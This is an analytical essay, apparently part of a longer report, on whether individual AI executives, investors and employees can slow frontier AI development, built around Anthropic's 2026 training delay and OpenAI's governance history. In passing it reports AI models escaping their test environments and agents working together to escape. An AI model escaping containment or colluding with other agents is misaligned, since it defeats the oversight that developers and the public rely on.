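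Of the replies, *human agency at stake* addresses individual influence most directly. It accepts that automation is inevitable but argues that it can lead to different outcomes for societies, because power is very unequally distributed and some people's acts count for far more than others'. This is plausible for control of AI, since two countries with the same technology can have very different governments. It is less convincing for the existence of the technology. Hall and Héroult independently invented the same aluminium smelting process in 1886, which suggests that a technology may arrive even if a particular person doesn't develop it.

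Mechanize also has a commercial interest in people believing that resistance is futile. That is a reason to examine the argument carefully, but it doesn't make the argument wrong.

### How close the rivals are

A company is most replaceable when the next one is close behind. If the gaps are as small as Amodei estimates, a six-week delay could use up about half of a three-month lead over an American rival, but less than a quarter of a six-month lead over a Chinese one. These gaps are one chief executive's estimate, and smaller gaps make his own company's delay look more generous.

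The companies' ranking also changes. Mowshowitz says Anthropic went through a rough patch in the third quarter of 2026, when its models compared less well with competitors' models and OpenAI's Astra impressed people. A company that was recently behind can't safely assume it will still be ahead after a pause. RogerDearnaley suspects that the Chinese companies have been falling further behind because Anthropic and OpenAI have made it harder to train other models on the outputs of their own, a technique known as distillation. If so, American executives have somewhat more room to slow down than they had a year earlier.

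A short gap between a leader and a follower can make the leader seem more replaceable than it was. In January 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a model comparable to OpenAI's o1, only four months after o1 appeared. But OpenAI had already demonstrated that training a model to reason at length worked. Without that demonstration, DeepSeek might have taken longer or tried something else, so the gap shows only how quickly it could follow. Hall and Héroult's case is better evidence of what would have happened without one of them, because they didn't copy each other.

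### What companies promise to do alone

AI companies have made their own safety rules depend on their rivals. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy originally committed it, in September 2023, to pause training if its safety measures couldn't keep up with its models. Under Version 3, the company would delay development as needed until it had a strong argument that it had contained the catastrophic risk, or until it no longer had a lead over its competitors. A company with a two-month lead would therefore have to delay for at most about two months, and a company in second place might not have to delay at all.

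OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of April 2025 allowed the company to relax its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI first had to confirm that the risks had changed, publicly acknowledge the adjustment, and conclude that it would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. According to InfoQ's *真希望谷歌把他们碾碎* (2026), OpenAI published a new framework for managing safety throughout a model's life on 18 November 2026, so those terms may have changed.

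Clauses like these make it matter less who is in charge. If the rules allow a company to match a careless competitor, a cautious chief executive has to argue for doing more than the rules require. But someone still has to judge whether the company has a lead and whether a rival's safeguards are comparable, and executives could easily disagree about both.

When Anthropic filed for its share sale in October, it told investors that "closing the loop", using AI to build better AI, was the core of its business plan, and warned that it would lose to its rivals if it failed to do this. As Mowshowitz reads the filing, the company would bring in outside evaluators on its own but would slow down only if the whole industry did.

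Five weeks later Amodei announced a six-week slowdown. He may have changed his mind, or he may have thought six weeks too short to count as the kind of slowdown the filing ruled out. Mowshowitz had already suspected that Anthropic was playing down its willingness to make sacrifices for safety in order to sound like a normal company. A statement that a company won't act alone is therefore imperfect evidence of what its chief executive will do.

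### Why Amodei wanted to slow down

In his September essay, Amodei proposed *pacing*, or slowing the growth of AI capabilities without stopping it, so that safety work can keep up. He was worried by the speed of AI progress and by the attack on Hugging Face. The attack did little damage, but he feared that within 6 to 12 months a similar swarm of agents could take over computers across the internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

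He also explained why he had not supported a pause in 2023. Models at that time could barely act on their own or deceive anyone, so researchers would have had little to study during the extra time. He compared studying those models to learning about human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Current models misbehave in ways that researchers can investigate, which makes extra time more valuable now.

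Amodei's plan had three steps, and Anthropic committed to only the first on its own, which was to open itself to outside evaluators. In the second, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, with help from governments. In the third, the United States and its allies would seek an agreement with China. For the later steps, Amodei accepted at least part of the argument that a rival would do the same thing anyway, since he wanted to slow down without giving up commercial advantage or the American lead.

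*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) begins from the claim that the people who build AI can change how dangerous it is. Amodei argues that the risk depends on how carefully they train a model, whether they can see what it is doing internally, and whether they are willing to hold it back. He still considers a full pause infeasible and undesirable, because he thinks that AI will bring great benefits, that authoritarian states must not build it first, and that it is possible to build it safely. He writes that Anthropic would stop if it no longer believed AI could be built safely.

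Rojas (2026), in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January*, reports that besides delaying the run, Anthropic moved more than 100 technical employees from work on advancing its models to projects such as alignment. Customers kept access to all of Anthropic's existing models. Lotz adds that Amodei was prepared to postpone the run further if necessary.

Another commenter on StanislavKrym's post asked whether the delay was genuine, since Anthropic might just have finished pretraining one group of models and be about to spend several weeks refining them. A gap before the next run would then be part of the normal cycle. A third commenter replied that someone inside the company would probably expose a false claim this public. The transfer of staff is better evidence that Anthropic gave something up, because a company only waiting for its next run would have no reason to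 move them.

### What OpenAI did before and after

Heath (2026), in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training*, reported on 18 August that OpenAI had paused frontier training and moved resources to safety after an unreleased model escaped its test environment. According to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, OpenAI said in November that it had paused training and testing of its most capable models in September "at a real competitive cost".

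Altman was also considering a joint slowdown before Amodei's September essay appeared. The day before the essay, *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* (Siddiqui, 2026) reported that he had raised the idea of a voluntary pause with rivals at a staff meeting. Former researchers had warned publicly, employees had resigned, and there had been news of agents working together to escape their test environments. More than 1,200 employees of frontier companies signed a statement, quoted in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, asking the US government to help develop the means to pace AI.

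Amodei's desire to slow down was less unusual in 2026 than it would have been in 2024. A different head of Anthropic might well have wanted the same under the same pressures. His choice to delay without an incident at his own company was more unusual. OpenAI stopped after one of its models had broken out, when many executives would have stopped. *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* (Lotz, 2026) describes the delay Anthropic announced as proactive.

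OpenAI responded within hours of the November announcement with *People must remain in control of the future*, in which Altman and Brockman proposed limits on how far superintelligence, meaning AI well beyond human ability, should surpass people. The limits could loosen as safety methods improved, but companies would have to prove they had adequate safeguards before crossing each threshold. Reece (2026) observes in *Today's AI safety posts* that Amodei was more concerned with how fast AI advances, while OpenAI's leaders were more concerned with how much smarter than people it becomes.

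That was a proposal for the whole industry, and OpenAI did not extend its own pause to match Anthropic's delay. InfoQ notes that Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, had suggested a common measure of AI capability on 22 November, so the proposal was not simply a reaction to Amodei. Pachocki wanted companies to use perplexity, a score of how well a model predicts text. Google, Meta and SpaceX do not appear to have announced matching delays in the days that followed.

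Constantin points out that OpenAI's post did not specify where the first limit should be, who would check that companies obeyed it, or what would happen to companies that didn't. Shared scores might make an agreement easier to check. Without an agreement, sharing scores could make things worse, according to the race model, because a leader who knew a rival was close behind would have more reason to cut corners.

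Competition law is another obstacle to an agreement. It exists partly to stop companies from restricting supply together, so competitors that discuss slowing their products may break it. Amodei asked the US government for a narrow waiver to permit such talks. By October OpenAI's staff had heard about three pacing proposals, and The Information's *OpenAI's 'Pacing 2.0' Problem* predicted that getting every frontier developer to accept one would be difficult.

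### Why six weeks became two or three days

The AI Futures Project, the forecasting group behind *AI 2027*, used a model to estimate how far the 42-day delay would push back the arrival of dangerous capabilities. The median estimate was only 2 to 3 days, or about 5 to 7% of the delay (Lifland, 2026, *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*). Lifland thinks the model slightly underestimates the effect.

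Lifland explains the 5 to 7% mainly by what happens inside Anthropic, so the figure doesn't show that rivals cancel the other 93 to 95%. The company postponed one pretraining run and did not stop its research. Its staff can still test new training methods, run smaller experiments and use existing models to write code. Anthropic can then apply what they learn to the large run when it starts in January. Even a company with no competitors might therefore gain only a few days from the same delay.

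The result reflects the kind of delay Amodei chose more than the power of competition. An executive who also stopped the smaller experiments would presumably gain more time, but the company would lose more ground. The estimate doesn't show how much of that extra time rivals would cancel.

The figure also measures only when dangerous capabilities arrive, not whether the next Claude model is better aligned or its weights are harder to steal. If 100 people worked on safety for those six weeks, they would do about eleven and a half person-years of work. Some of that work could make a significant difference even if the model arrived on the same day. Better security might also preserve the American lead, since a thief who copied the weights could close a gap of many months overnight.

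The estimate also excludes any effect on politics or on other companies' behaviour. If the announcement helped persuade Congress to regulate every frontier company, those 2 to 3 days would be a small part of its effect, but it could do harm if it convinced the public that voluntary measures were enough.

### Waiting before AI improves AI

Anthropic waits 14 days before using a new frontier model to help improve later ones, and this wait may matter more than the training delay. It targets *recursive self-improvement*, in which AI systems are used to build more capable AI systems, which then do the same. The wait gives people time to examine a new model before it starts work on its successor.

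Amodei wants the law to require a longer wait, of perhaps 60 to 90 days at first, with a government agency able to extend it. Lifland gives median projections for both:

| Restriction | Delay to full automation of AI research | Delay to automation of nearly all white-collar work |
|---|---|---|
| 14-day wait | about 2 weeks | about 4 weeks |
| 60-to-90-day wait | about 2 months | about 3.5 to 5 months |

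These numbers are very uncertain. The projection for the 14-day wait assumes the wait stays in place throughout the period of rapid AI progress. The projection for the longer wait assumes the wait begins in January 2027 and covers every small improvement to a model, which Lifland calls generous.

The 14-day wait is a third as long as the training delay, but its projected effect is several times larger because it applies again with each new model. Unlike a single late training run, it also interrupts the process expected to drive most of the acceleration.

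Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, finds even this hopelessly inadequate. He supposes that six more generations of Claude would produce an AI that Anthropic could no longer stop. Six 14-day waits give a total delay of 84 days, assuming, as he does, that no progress occurs during them. In practice, Anthropic would keep working with its older models, which may help explain why Lifland's projections are much shorter.

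The same arithmetic suggests why Anthropic might accept a 14-day wait on its own but want a law for anything longer. Over six generations, waits of 60 to 90 days would add up to 360 to 540 days. Losing even a fraction of that time could easily put the company behind American rivals that are a few months away. With 14-day waits, it could lose at most 84 days, and probably far fewer.

Häggström argues that anyone on course to destroy the world should take every chance to delay or prevent it, whatever competitors do. He supports SURA, or "Stop Unilaterally and Raise Awareness". Raising awareness is important because if a company stopped work and told the public why, the alarm this caused might achieve more than the stoppage itself. Someone who agrees with RogerDearnaley could reply that the alarm might fail, leaving a less careful company in front.

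Lifland also wants a much longer slowdown but puts more weight on other countries. He thinks reducing the risk to a very low level would take many years, far longer than the American lead over China, so neither a single American company nor the whole American industry could do it alone. He would pause AI research as soon as possible to gain time and show China that the United States was serious about a deal. If negotiations failed and China seemed determined to race, he would resume research as slowly as the United States could without losing. By this reasoning, a president is more likely than a chief executive to have the most influence over a long delay.

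### Whether rivals copy caution

Amodei believes competition can produce a "race to the top" on safety, because companies compete for staff, customers and good publicity as well as on speed. When recruits join Anthropic because of a responsible practice, Amodei asks them to tell the companies they turned down why. He writes in the second pacing essay that after a few recruits have done so, those companies almost always become much more interested in the practice. Anthropic also publishes safety techniques that competitors can use.

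If Amodei is right, one company's caution could have a surviving share above 1. But he is describing his own company's strategy, so cases with public dates are more useful evidence.

The clearest example of one company copying another is the offer of access to outside evaluators. Within a day of Amodei's September essay, Altman promised that OpenAI would give evaluators access similar to what Anthropic had promised (Constantin, 2026, *Sam Altman backs Dario Amodei's call to slow down*). Musk posted that "Dario is right". Later that month, the White House accord encouraged outside evaluation across the industry. Altman's promise is good evidence of copying because it referred directly to Anthropic's, although a working arrangement would be stronger evidence.

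An older case is harder to interpret. Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023, OpenAI followed with its Preparedness Framework that December, and Google DeepMind released its framework in May 2024. Days later, at a summit in Seoul, 16 companies promised to publish such policies. The order fits Amodei's account, but governments were also asking companies for safety policies then, so some of these frameworks would probably have appeared without Anthropic's example.

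Good practice can also spread to Anthropic from other companies. InfoQ notes that a footnote in Amodei's November essay credits OpenAI with having assessed the risks of training and using models internally since the summer of 2026. In June, Amodei had welcomed other companies starting to agree with positions Anthropic had held for years. Their agreement doesn't show that Anthropic persuaded them, because all the companies had seen the same increase in AI's hacking abilities.

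The measures that spread fastest demanded relatively little of companies. Giving evaluators desks and laptops means giving up some privacy, which is easier to accept than the customers a company might lose by postponing its best model. OpenAI did accept a burdensome pause, but only after its own model had escaped, so the pause is not evidence that it was following Anthropic. It would be better evidence if a rival that had suffered no incident adopted the 14-day wait and kept to it when it was behind.

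Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, objects that by staying at the frontier, Anthropic encourages competitors to build superintelligence sooner as well as to improve their safety practices. He considers even Anthropic's standards woefully inadequate, so he doubts that the improvement is worth the acceleration. He likes the recruitment mechanism, but warns that applicants who know what Anthropic wants to hear may exaggerate how much they care about a practice, which would give other companies a false impression of what attracts staff.

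Amodei admits that a leading company can do more to raise other companies' standards, but that being ahead also speeds up the field. In a footnote he adds that the race to the top still works to some extent for a company that is not in the lead. Mowshowitz uses this point against him, and it does weaken the case for keeping up whatever the consequences. A company that fell a few weeks behind could still hire good people, publish its methods and embarrass careless competitors. It would have much less influence over what happened to the most capable model, because someone else would own it.

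## How far investors and employees can overrule executives

A chief executive who slows development still needs investors' money to pay for computers and still has to keep researchers from leaving. Investors and employees can therefore resist a decision even when they have no vote on it. Their support can also keep an executive in office when the directors want someone else.

### How money limits executives whom shareholders can't dismiss

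The need for new funds puts the most direct pressure on executives. A company that spends more than it earns must keep raising money from investors or lenders, who can refuse, offer less or set conditions. The power of these investors and lenders depends largely on how long the company can operate without new money.

Debts and leases commit a company to future payments, whatever its executives decide later. AI companies order computing capacity well before they use it. *Founder control, Trump risk, giant losses* (Hoffman, Gold and Goswami, 2026) puts Anthropic's future leases for computing and infrastructure at $417 billion. *Anthropic After the IPO* (Zinner, 2026), a newsletter article based on the company's final prospectus, puts Anthropic's contractual commitments, a wider category, at roughly $900 billion. About $70.7 billion of that falls due in the twelve months after 30 September 2026.

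At that rate, Anthropic owes about $8 billion every six weeks, and it has delayed its next pretraining run by six weeks. It can still use the computers to serve customers or run smaller experiments, so a short delay wastes little. A delay long enough to lose customers would be much harder to afford.

Anthropic now has a lot of cash to meet these bills. Its public offering, the largest on record according to Ortutay (2026) in *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, raised about $81 billion. A private sale alongside it added $26 billion, and the banks running the offering took up extra shares, bringing the total to nearly $120 billion. Zinner reports that Anthropic expects to keep about $117 billion after paying fees and existing shareholders who sold stock. That would cover about 20 months of commitments at the current rate even if the company earned nothing,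 but only 13% of the full $900 billion.

Google, Nvidia, AMD, Broadcom, Micron, Microsoft and TSMC Partners bought the privately sold shares. Five of the seven already supply Anthropic with chips or computing capacity, directly or through partners. Broadcom supplies equipment and offers financing to help Anthropic pay the rent, and in November it bought about $1 billion of Anthropic stock. AMD had agreed to buy up to $5 billion of stock in stages, as Anthropic received and deployed AMD's chips, but has now paid half of that in advance.

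The suppliers' new shares carry no vote on general matters, but their contracts govern when Anthropic can draw on financing and what happens if it doesn't pay the rent. Zinner points out that having these rights doesn't mean any supplier has used them to pressure the company. Still, an executive planning a year-long slowdown would have to consider them. If Anthropic deployed fewer AMD chips, for example, it might not receive the rest of AMD's money.

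These arrangements also connect one company's decisions to many others. The Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report* (2026) described AI financing as "increasingly complex, circular and opaque" and warned that it makes stress in one part of the financial system more likely to spread. According to Dow Jones' *BOE Warns Scale and Breadth Of AI Financing Poses Threat* (2026), the Bank estimates that hyperscalers, the technology companies that run the largest data centres, will issue more than $305 billion of AI-related bonds in 2026, over twice as much as in 2025. The Bank also puts their debts and off-balance-sheet commitments at more than $4 trillion, and thinks those commitments could come under strain if people lowered their expectations of AI revenue.

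A long slowdown at a leading company could lower those expectations, so suppliers and their lenders would have reason to object. But the same fragility could force an ambitious executive to slow down, because a company that can't borrow may be unable to pay for larger training runs.

The share price affects the company less directly. Anthropic receives nothing when investors trade its shares, but a lower price means it must give up more of the company to raise the same sum. The effect is modest for a company this valuable. Raising $30 billion takes 2% of the company at a valuation of $1.5 trillion, and 4% at half that valuation. A fall may matter more to researchers whose pay includes stock and who have offers from competitors.

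Shareholders can also sue. Those who buy in a public offering can claim damages if the registration statement left out something important, without having to prove that the company meant to deceive them. Amodei announced the training delay eleven days after the stock market debut. If the shares had then collapsed, lawyers would probably have asked when executives first planned the delay.

### What public benefit status protects

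Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, a type of company whose directors must weigh other goals alongside profit. According to Anthropic's filing, its directors must balance shareholders' financial interests, the interests of people whom the company materially affects, and the responsible development of advanced AI for humanity's long-term benefit. OpenAI's commercial company is also a public benefit corporation.

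This status mainly protects directors from the complaint that they should have made more money. If a shareholder sued over the six-week delay, the directors could reply that the law required them to consider safety too. Delaware law, under which Anthropic is incorporated, accepts a decision about how to balance these aims if the directors were informed and disinterested and a person of sound judgement could have approved it. Courts already give directors of ordinary companies wide freedom in business decisions, so the extra protection may be smaller than it sounds.

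Directors who weighed the risks and chose to release a model early could also defend themselves under the same standard. People harmed by the model couldn't sue to enforce the balancing requirement, because Delaware reserves that right for shareholders. In a listed company, the shareholders who sue must together own at least 2% of the stock or $2 million worth, whichever is less.

Shareholders' weak voting power also protects executives. Public investors can't remove Amodei for slowing down, because the founders and the Long-Term Benefit Trust choose the directors. But Anthropic still has to pay rent, and investors can refuse to buy new shares. Its legal form and voting rules let executives pursue an unpopular policy for a period that depends largely on how much cash the company has.

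### How investors reacted to the delay

*Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Anthropic's shares rose roughly 7% when the market opened on 30 November, after Amodei announced the delay. The company had gone public at a valuation of about $1.5 trillion, and a 7% rise on that is around $100 billion.

The opening price reflected several things at once, so it doesn't show that investors paid $100 billion for caution. Nolan notes that rumours had spread over the weekend that Anthropic had made a breakthrough in using AI to defeat encryption. The company had not confirmed them, and some experts thought them overblown, but they may have encouraged buyers. AI shares had also been swinging wildly for weeks.

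The reaction at least suggests that investors didn't see a six-week delay as a disaster. They may have thought it would cost little, or that better security would protect a valuable product. Neither reason would necessarily apply to a six-month delay, which could let competitors take Anthropic's customers.

The timing also helped. Amodei announced the delay just after Anthropic raised more money than ever before, so it needed investors' approval less than it had a month earlier. A company still looking for money would have been a harder test.

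### Altman's reason for waiting

OpenAI was such a company. On 11 September 2026 Altman told Fortune's editor-in-chief, Alyson Shontell, that "given everything happening with safety" it would be "an ill-advised moment to go public". He ruled out an IPO in 2026 and said OpenAI felt no pressure to hold one. Garfinkle (2026), in *Sam Altman says OpenAI's IPO window has been pushed to 2027*, takes the safety concerns seriously but wonders whether apocalyptic fears are easier to talk about than present problems.

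OpenAI was having trouble raising money. That month it set out to raise $30 billion privately, at a valuation of at least $1.4 trillion. By the end of October it had cut the target to about $20 billion, after some investors reduced their commitments during a sell-off in AI stocks (Dina, 2026, *OpenAI funding round target cut to $20bn as investors pull back*). In early December it was still trying to complete the round, at a valuation of $1.25 trillion. One financial adviser said that not one wealthy client had shown interest (Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI Struggles to Close $20 Billion Funding Round as Investors Balk*).

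OpenAI had received about $11 billion by early November. Radar Digital's *OpenAI struggles to raise US$ 20 billion and postpones IPO* (2026) cites a projection that the company could use up $45 billion of cash in 2026. At that rate, $11 billion would last about three months. OpenAI also had other funds, including from a March round in which investors committed $122 billion. But its operating loss in the third quarter was reportedly about $13.5 billion, compared with $567 million at Anthropic. Going public would have meant publishing those results and inviting the comparison.

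Both explanations for the postponement may be true. The weak demand became public several weeks after Altman spoke, so there is no clear sign that he was covering for a failed fundraising. But many chief executives with losses that large would have waited, whatever they thought about safety, so the decision is poor evidence of Altman's personal caution.

His company's September training pause is better evidence, because OpenAI began asking investors for $30 billion the same month. A need for capital evidently doesn't rule out a temporary pause, although it may make a long one very difficult.

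### Whether technology follows money

Dave Karpf, who studies technology and politics, thinks commercial pressure is too strong for anyone to rely on an executive's good intentions. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026), published five days after Amodei's September essay, he argues that the arc of any emerging technology "bends toward money". He believes Amodei is sincere but puts his commercial ambitions ahead of his concern for safety. As evidence, he points out that Amodei was "not worried enough to delay going public".

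Karpf argues that the outcome isn't inevitable, because regulation changes what is profitable and therefore what companies build. But he objects to letting the industry design that regulation. He thinks Amodei's proposals all benefit Anthropic and that the company could revise them whenever they got in its way.

Karpf applies the argument to Amodei's offer of desks and employee-like access for outside evaluators. He has seen Anthropic advertise entry-level jobs at around $400,000 a year. An evaluator who does similar work beside those employees for a fifth of the pay will eventually apply for a job there. Matching the salaries would create another problem if the money came from people with a large stake in Anthropic. Karpf compares the arrangement to Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that approved the energy company Enron's books before Enron collapsed in 2001.

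The November delay doesn't refute him. It came after the share sale, postponed only one training run and didn't stop Anthropic from selling its existing models. Anthropic's refusal of the Pentagon's terms in February is a better test because it put government business at risk, and an executive who cared only about money would probably have signed. Yet Anthropic still raised a record sum nine months later, so the refusal shows that the company could afford to risk that business for a principle, but not what Amodei would do if a principle threatened the whole company.

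Karpf's case for public regulation is strong even if Amodei is unusually conscientious, because Amodei could leave, change his mind or lose his influence. The argument is less convincing as an explanation of every decision, because financial pressure makes some options more attractive but does not always rule out the others.

### Five days at OpenAI

In November 2023, investors and employees together defeated OpenAI's non-profit board, which had the legal right to dismiss the chief executive, Altman. The board controlled OpenAI's commercial business and had six members: Altman; Brockman, the chair; Ilya Sutskever, the chief scientist; and three outside directors, Adam D'Angelo, Helen Toner and Tasha McCauley. Microsoft had committed about $13 billion to the business but had no seat on the board, and other investors had no vote on who ran the business.

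Sutskever described the preparations in an October 2025 deposition for *Musk v. OpenAI*, the lawsuit in which Musk, a co-founder of OpenAI, accused it of abandoning its charitable mission. He testified that he had considered removing Altman for at least a year and had been waiting for a board on which most members were not obviously friendly with Altman. At the outside directors' request, he wrote a 52-page memo accusing Altman of a pattern of lying and of setting executives against one another. Much of his evidence came from Mira Murati, the chief technology officer. He sent the memo as a disappearing email because he feared it would leak.

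On Friday 17 November, the four directors other than Altman and Brockman voted to dismiss Altman and told him on a video call. They said publicly that he had not been "consistently candid" with them, but gave no examples. They appointed Murati as interim chief executive and removed Brockman as chair. Microsoft learned of the decision only shortly before the public did. Brockman resigned that evening, as did three senior researchers, including Jakub Pachocki, now OpenAI's chief scientist. According to Sutskever, when executives warned that the company would fall apart without Altman, Toner replied that letting this happen could be consistent with its mission.

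On Saturday investors pressed for Altman's return. One of them, Thrive Capital, had been preparing to lead a purchase of employees' shares that valued OpenAI at about $86 billion, and the dismissal put that deal in doubt. OpenAI's chief operating officer, Brad Lightcap, told staff that the board had dismissed Altman over a breakdown in communication, not malfeasance. Over the weekend the directors discussed a merger with Anthropic, whose leaders would have taken charge of OpenAI. Sutskever testified that he was very unhappy about the idea but that the other directors were more supportive. The idea went no further after Anthropic raised practical obstacles.

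Altman came to the office on Sunday to negotiate, but the talks failed. That night the directors replaced Murati, who wanted Altman back, with Emmett Shear, a former chief executive of the video-streaming company Twitch. Within hours Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, announced that Altman and Brockman would lead a new AI research group at Microsoft.

On Monday, hundreds of OpenAI employees signed a letter threatening to join Sam Altman and Greg Brockman at Microsoft unless the directors resigned and brought both men back. Microsoft had assured the employees that it had jobs for all of them. More than 700 of about 770 employees eventually signed, including Murati and Sutskever. Sutskever wrote publicly that he deeply regretted his part in the board's actions. He later testified that he hadn't expected employees to cheer Altman's dismissal, but hadn't expected them to feel strongly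 about it either. Meanwhile, some investors were considering legal action against the board.

Late on Tuesday 21 November, the two sides agreed that Altman would return as chief executive. Sutskever, Toner and McCauley left the board. D'Angelo stayed and was joined by Bret Taylor, a former co-chief executive of Salesforce, and Larry Summers, a former US treasury secretary. Altman gave up his own seat for the time being and accepted an investigation. Microsoft later received a non-voting observer seat. In March 2024 WilmerHale, the law firm that ran the investigation, concluded that Altman's conduct had not required his removal, and he rejoined the board.

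### What the crisis says about Altman

The crisis supports the view that money and staff matter more than formal authority. The directors reversed their decision without being forced to by a court or shareholder vote, because they were about to control a company with almost no employees and a hostile main investor. Any director who wanted to dismiss a popular chief executive would have faced much the same problem.

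The episode also supports the view that Altman was very hard to replace. The directors appointed two replacements in three days and considered handing the company to Anthropic's leaders, but none of these options satisfied the staff. If OpenAI had depended only on investors' money and researchers' skills, a competent replacement should have been enough.

Both readings can be true, since much of Altman's power may have come from his ability to attract money and staff. But the two readings have different implications for an executive who wants to slow down. If investors and employees hold the power, they could force out a cautious executive as easily as they saved Altman. If loyalty to a particular leader matters more, a trusted executive could persuade them to accept a sacrifice that they would refuse if someone else asked.

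The events of 2023 at OpenAI don't show whether investors can overrule an executive, because Altman and the investors were on the same side when they overruled the board. No one knows what would have happened if Altman had wanted to stop training and Microsoft had wanted to continue.

Employees may also have been less loyal to Altman than the letter suggests. They stood to lose a lucrative share sale. The directors had given them little reason to support the dismissal, and Microsoft's offer let them leave without risking unemployment or separation from their colleagues. Fewer of them might have signed if the board had explained its decision clearly and Microsoft had made no offer. Nadella's quick response was therefore important, although almost any head of Microsoft would have wanted to protect a $13 billion investment.

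OpenAI depended on some senior people more than others. It kept releasing leading models after Sutskever and Murati left in 2024.

### Why researchers have bargaining power

Any company would struggle to replace 700 people at once, and frontier AI researchers are also scarce. Brookings' *Researchers United?*, by a venture capitalist who invests in AI, quotes an accomplished technologist's guess that perhaps 100 people in the world knew how to make a state-of-the-art model. The number has since grown, but the expertise can take years of doctoral study and experience with enormous clusters of chips, so a company can't quickly train replacements.

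Pay reflects this scarcity. The Brookings article mentions packages of $5 million or more a year for standout researchers, and by September 2026 Karpf was describing eight- and nine-figure offers to top engineers. A researcher with such an offer can leave on principle at little financial risk. Departing researchers can also found a competitor, as Anthropic's founders did after leaving OpenAI.

Researchers can also influence a company while they still work there. They decide which tests to run, which problems to mention and whom to recommend for a job, often before an executive knows there is a decision to make. But Brookings concedes that no single employee may be able to stop a release, because executives control the budget. When someone resigns over a company's direction, the replacement often has similar ideas, and the company carries on much as before.

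A resignation can still have an effect outside the company. In September 2026 Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had also worked at OpenAI, resigned from Anthropic and publicly warned that AI's makers were moving quickly and irresponsibly. Garfinkle writes that Altman was referring to the resulting outcry when he gave safety as his reason for postponing OpenAI's share sale. Amodei published his call for a slowdown the same weekend. Altman and Amodei both had other reasons, including the attack on Hugging Face, so Coxon may have affected the timing more than the decisions. He didn't stop Anthropic's share sale, and he spoke at a protest outside the company's headquarters on the day the shares debuted.

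This bargaining power may not last, because it depends on the company needing researchers' work, and AI systems are doing a growing share of that work. If a company could develop its next model with a tenth of its present staff, a letter from the other nine tenths threatening to quit would worry executives much less. The few researchers it still needed might then have more power than anyone except the executives.

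### What 1,171 employees asked for

Employees have also tried to act across companies. In a July 2026 statement, *Pacing the Frontier*, 1,171 people at frontier AI companies warned that companies might be close to automating AI research, and that capabilities could then advance faster than people's ability to understand or control the systems. They asked the US government to support international work on technical and political tools for controlling the pace of automated AI development.

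The statement's signatories wanted the option to slow down in case they needed it later, according to Stan (2026) in *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI*. They did not ask anyone to slow down immediately. The tools for slowing down might include ways to check that a company or country was keeping to an agreed limit.

Company leaders also supported the statement. Amodei signed it, along with four of Anthropic's other co-founders and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI, and Anthropic and OpenAI officially endorsed it. The statement is therefore little evidence of whether employees can overrule an executive, but it does show that many executives and researchers agreed that every company was under intense pressure not to slow down alone.

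Executives may really have so little choice that they need a government to help them stop, or they may find it convenient to ask for a distant international effort while they continue to compete. John Schulman, chief scientist of the AI company Thinking Machines, wanted companies to start designing pacing mechanisms voluntarily, before the government became involved. OpenAI's training pause and Anthropic's delay later that year showed that a company could do somewhat more alone than the statement implied.

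### The dismissal of three safety researchers

In the autumn, OpenAI dismissed Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, three employees who worked on safety and alignment. Wang had coined the term "pacing" as used by the statement's signatories, 394 of whom were OpenAI employees. Korbak had been the technical contact for METR, the institute that investigated the Hugging Face attack. Balesni had been working with other companies on commitments to preserve monitorability, which is people's ability to detect misbehaviour by reading a model's written reasoning.

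Korbak, Wang and Balesni gave their account in an open letter to OpenAI's safety bodies, *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*. The letter does not set out OpenAI's formal grounds for dismissing each of them, but it responds to accusations that they had leaked information to the press, dealt improperly with outside organisations, and gained access to an executive's email.

They deny being the source of an article in The Information about AI designs that would be harder to monitor, and say the leak damaged their own work. Korbak and Balesni say their contacts with outsiders were part of their jobs. OpenAI was still writing its policies during the Hugging Face investigation, and Balesni says he consulted his managers and removed sensitive details before sharing documents. Wang had permission to use an executive's email account for recruiting, and says she asked for her access to be removed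 when she no longer needed it. The IT department didn't remove it. She later opened a sensitive message by accident and told the executive within minutes.

There were also rumours that someone had shared a board-level memo. The three say OpenAI never raised this with them, so they had no chance to answer it.

A company has good reasons to protect executives' email and confidential research, and people who have just lost their jobs naturally describe their own conduct favorably in their letter. If they broke clear rules, OpenAI might have dismissed anyone who did the same, whatever their views on safety. But if the rules were as unsettled as Korbak and colleagues describe, whoever made the decision had wide discretion, and another manager might have given a warning.

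The dismissals show that rare expertise gives employees only limited power. All three had such expertise, and Balesni says some senior people supported his work, but this didn't protect them. Three employees on their own could threaten very little, whereas in 2023 the staff had threatened to leave together, with jobs waiting for them at Microsoft.

The three were more worried about the people who remained. They wrote that their former colleagues had become afraid to speak openly or work with outside experts, and they urged OpenAI to keep its promise to give outside evaluators access and to state clearly what employees may share. If researchers stop reporting problems for fear of being fired, executives may still have full authority over releases but lack the information they need to use it well.

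## Whether AI is unusual compared with other industries and technologies

Other people in the same jobs would probably have made some of the AI industry's decisions of 2026 differently. The head of a shoe company also makes choices that someone else would not have made, so to say that a few people matter *unusually* much in AI, we need to know how much individuals matter elsewhere. Management researchers have measured this for thousands of chief executives. Earlier dangerous technologies offer far fewer cases, but those cases are more like the decisions made about AI.

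### How researchers measure a chief executive's effect

In 1972 the sociologists Stanley Lieberson and James O'Connor tried to work out how much of the difference in profits among 167 large American companies was due to their leaders. Later researchers have mostly followed their method. They collect many companies' results over 15 to 20 years, often using return on assets, which is a year's profit divided by the value of everything the company owns. They then divide the variation in those results in four steps:

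1. **Year.** Most companies earn less in a recession, whoever runs them.
2. **Industry.** Some industries are more profitable than others.
3. **Company.** Some companies do better than their industry over the whole period.
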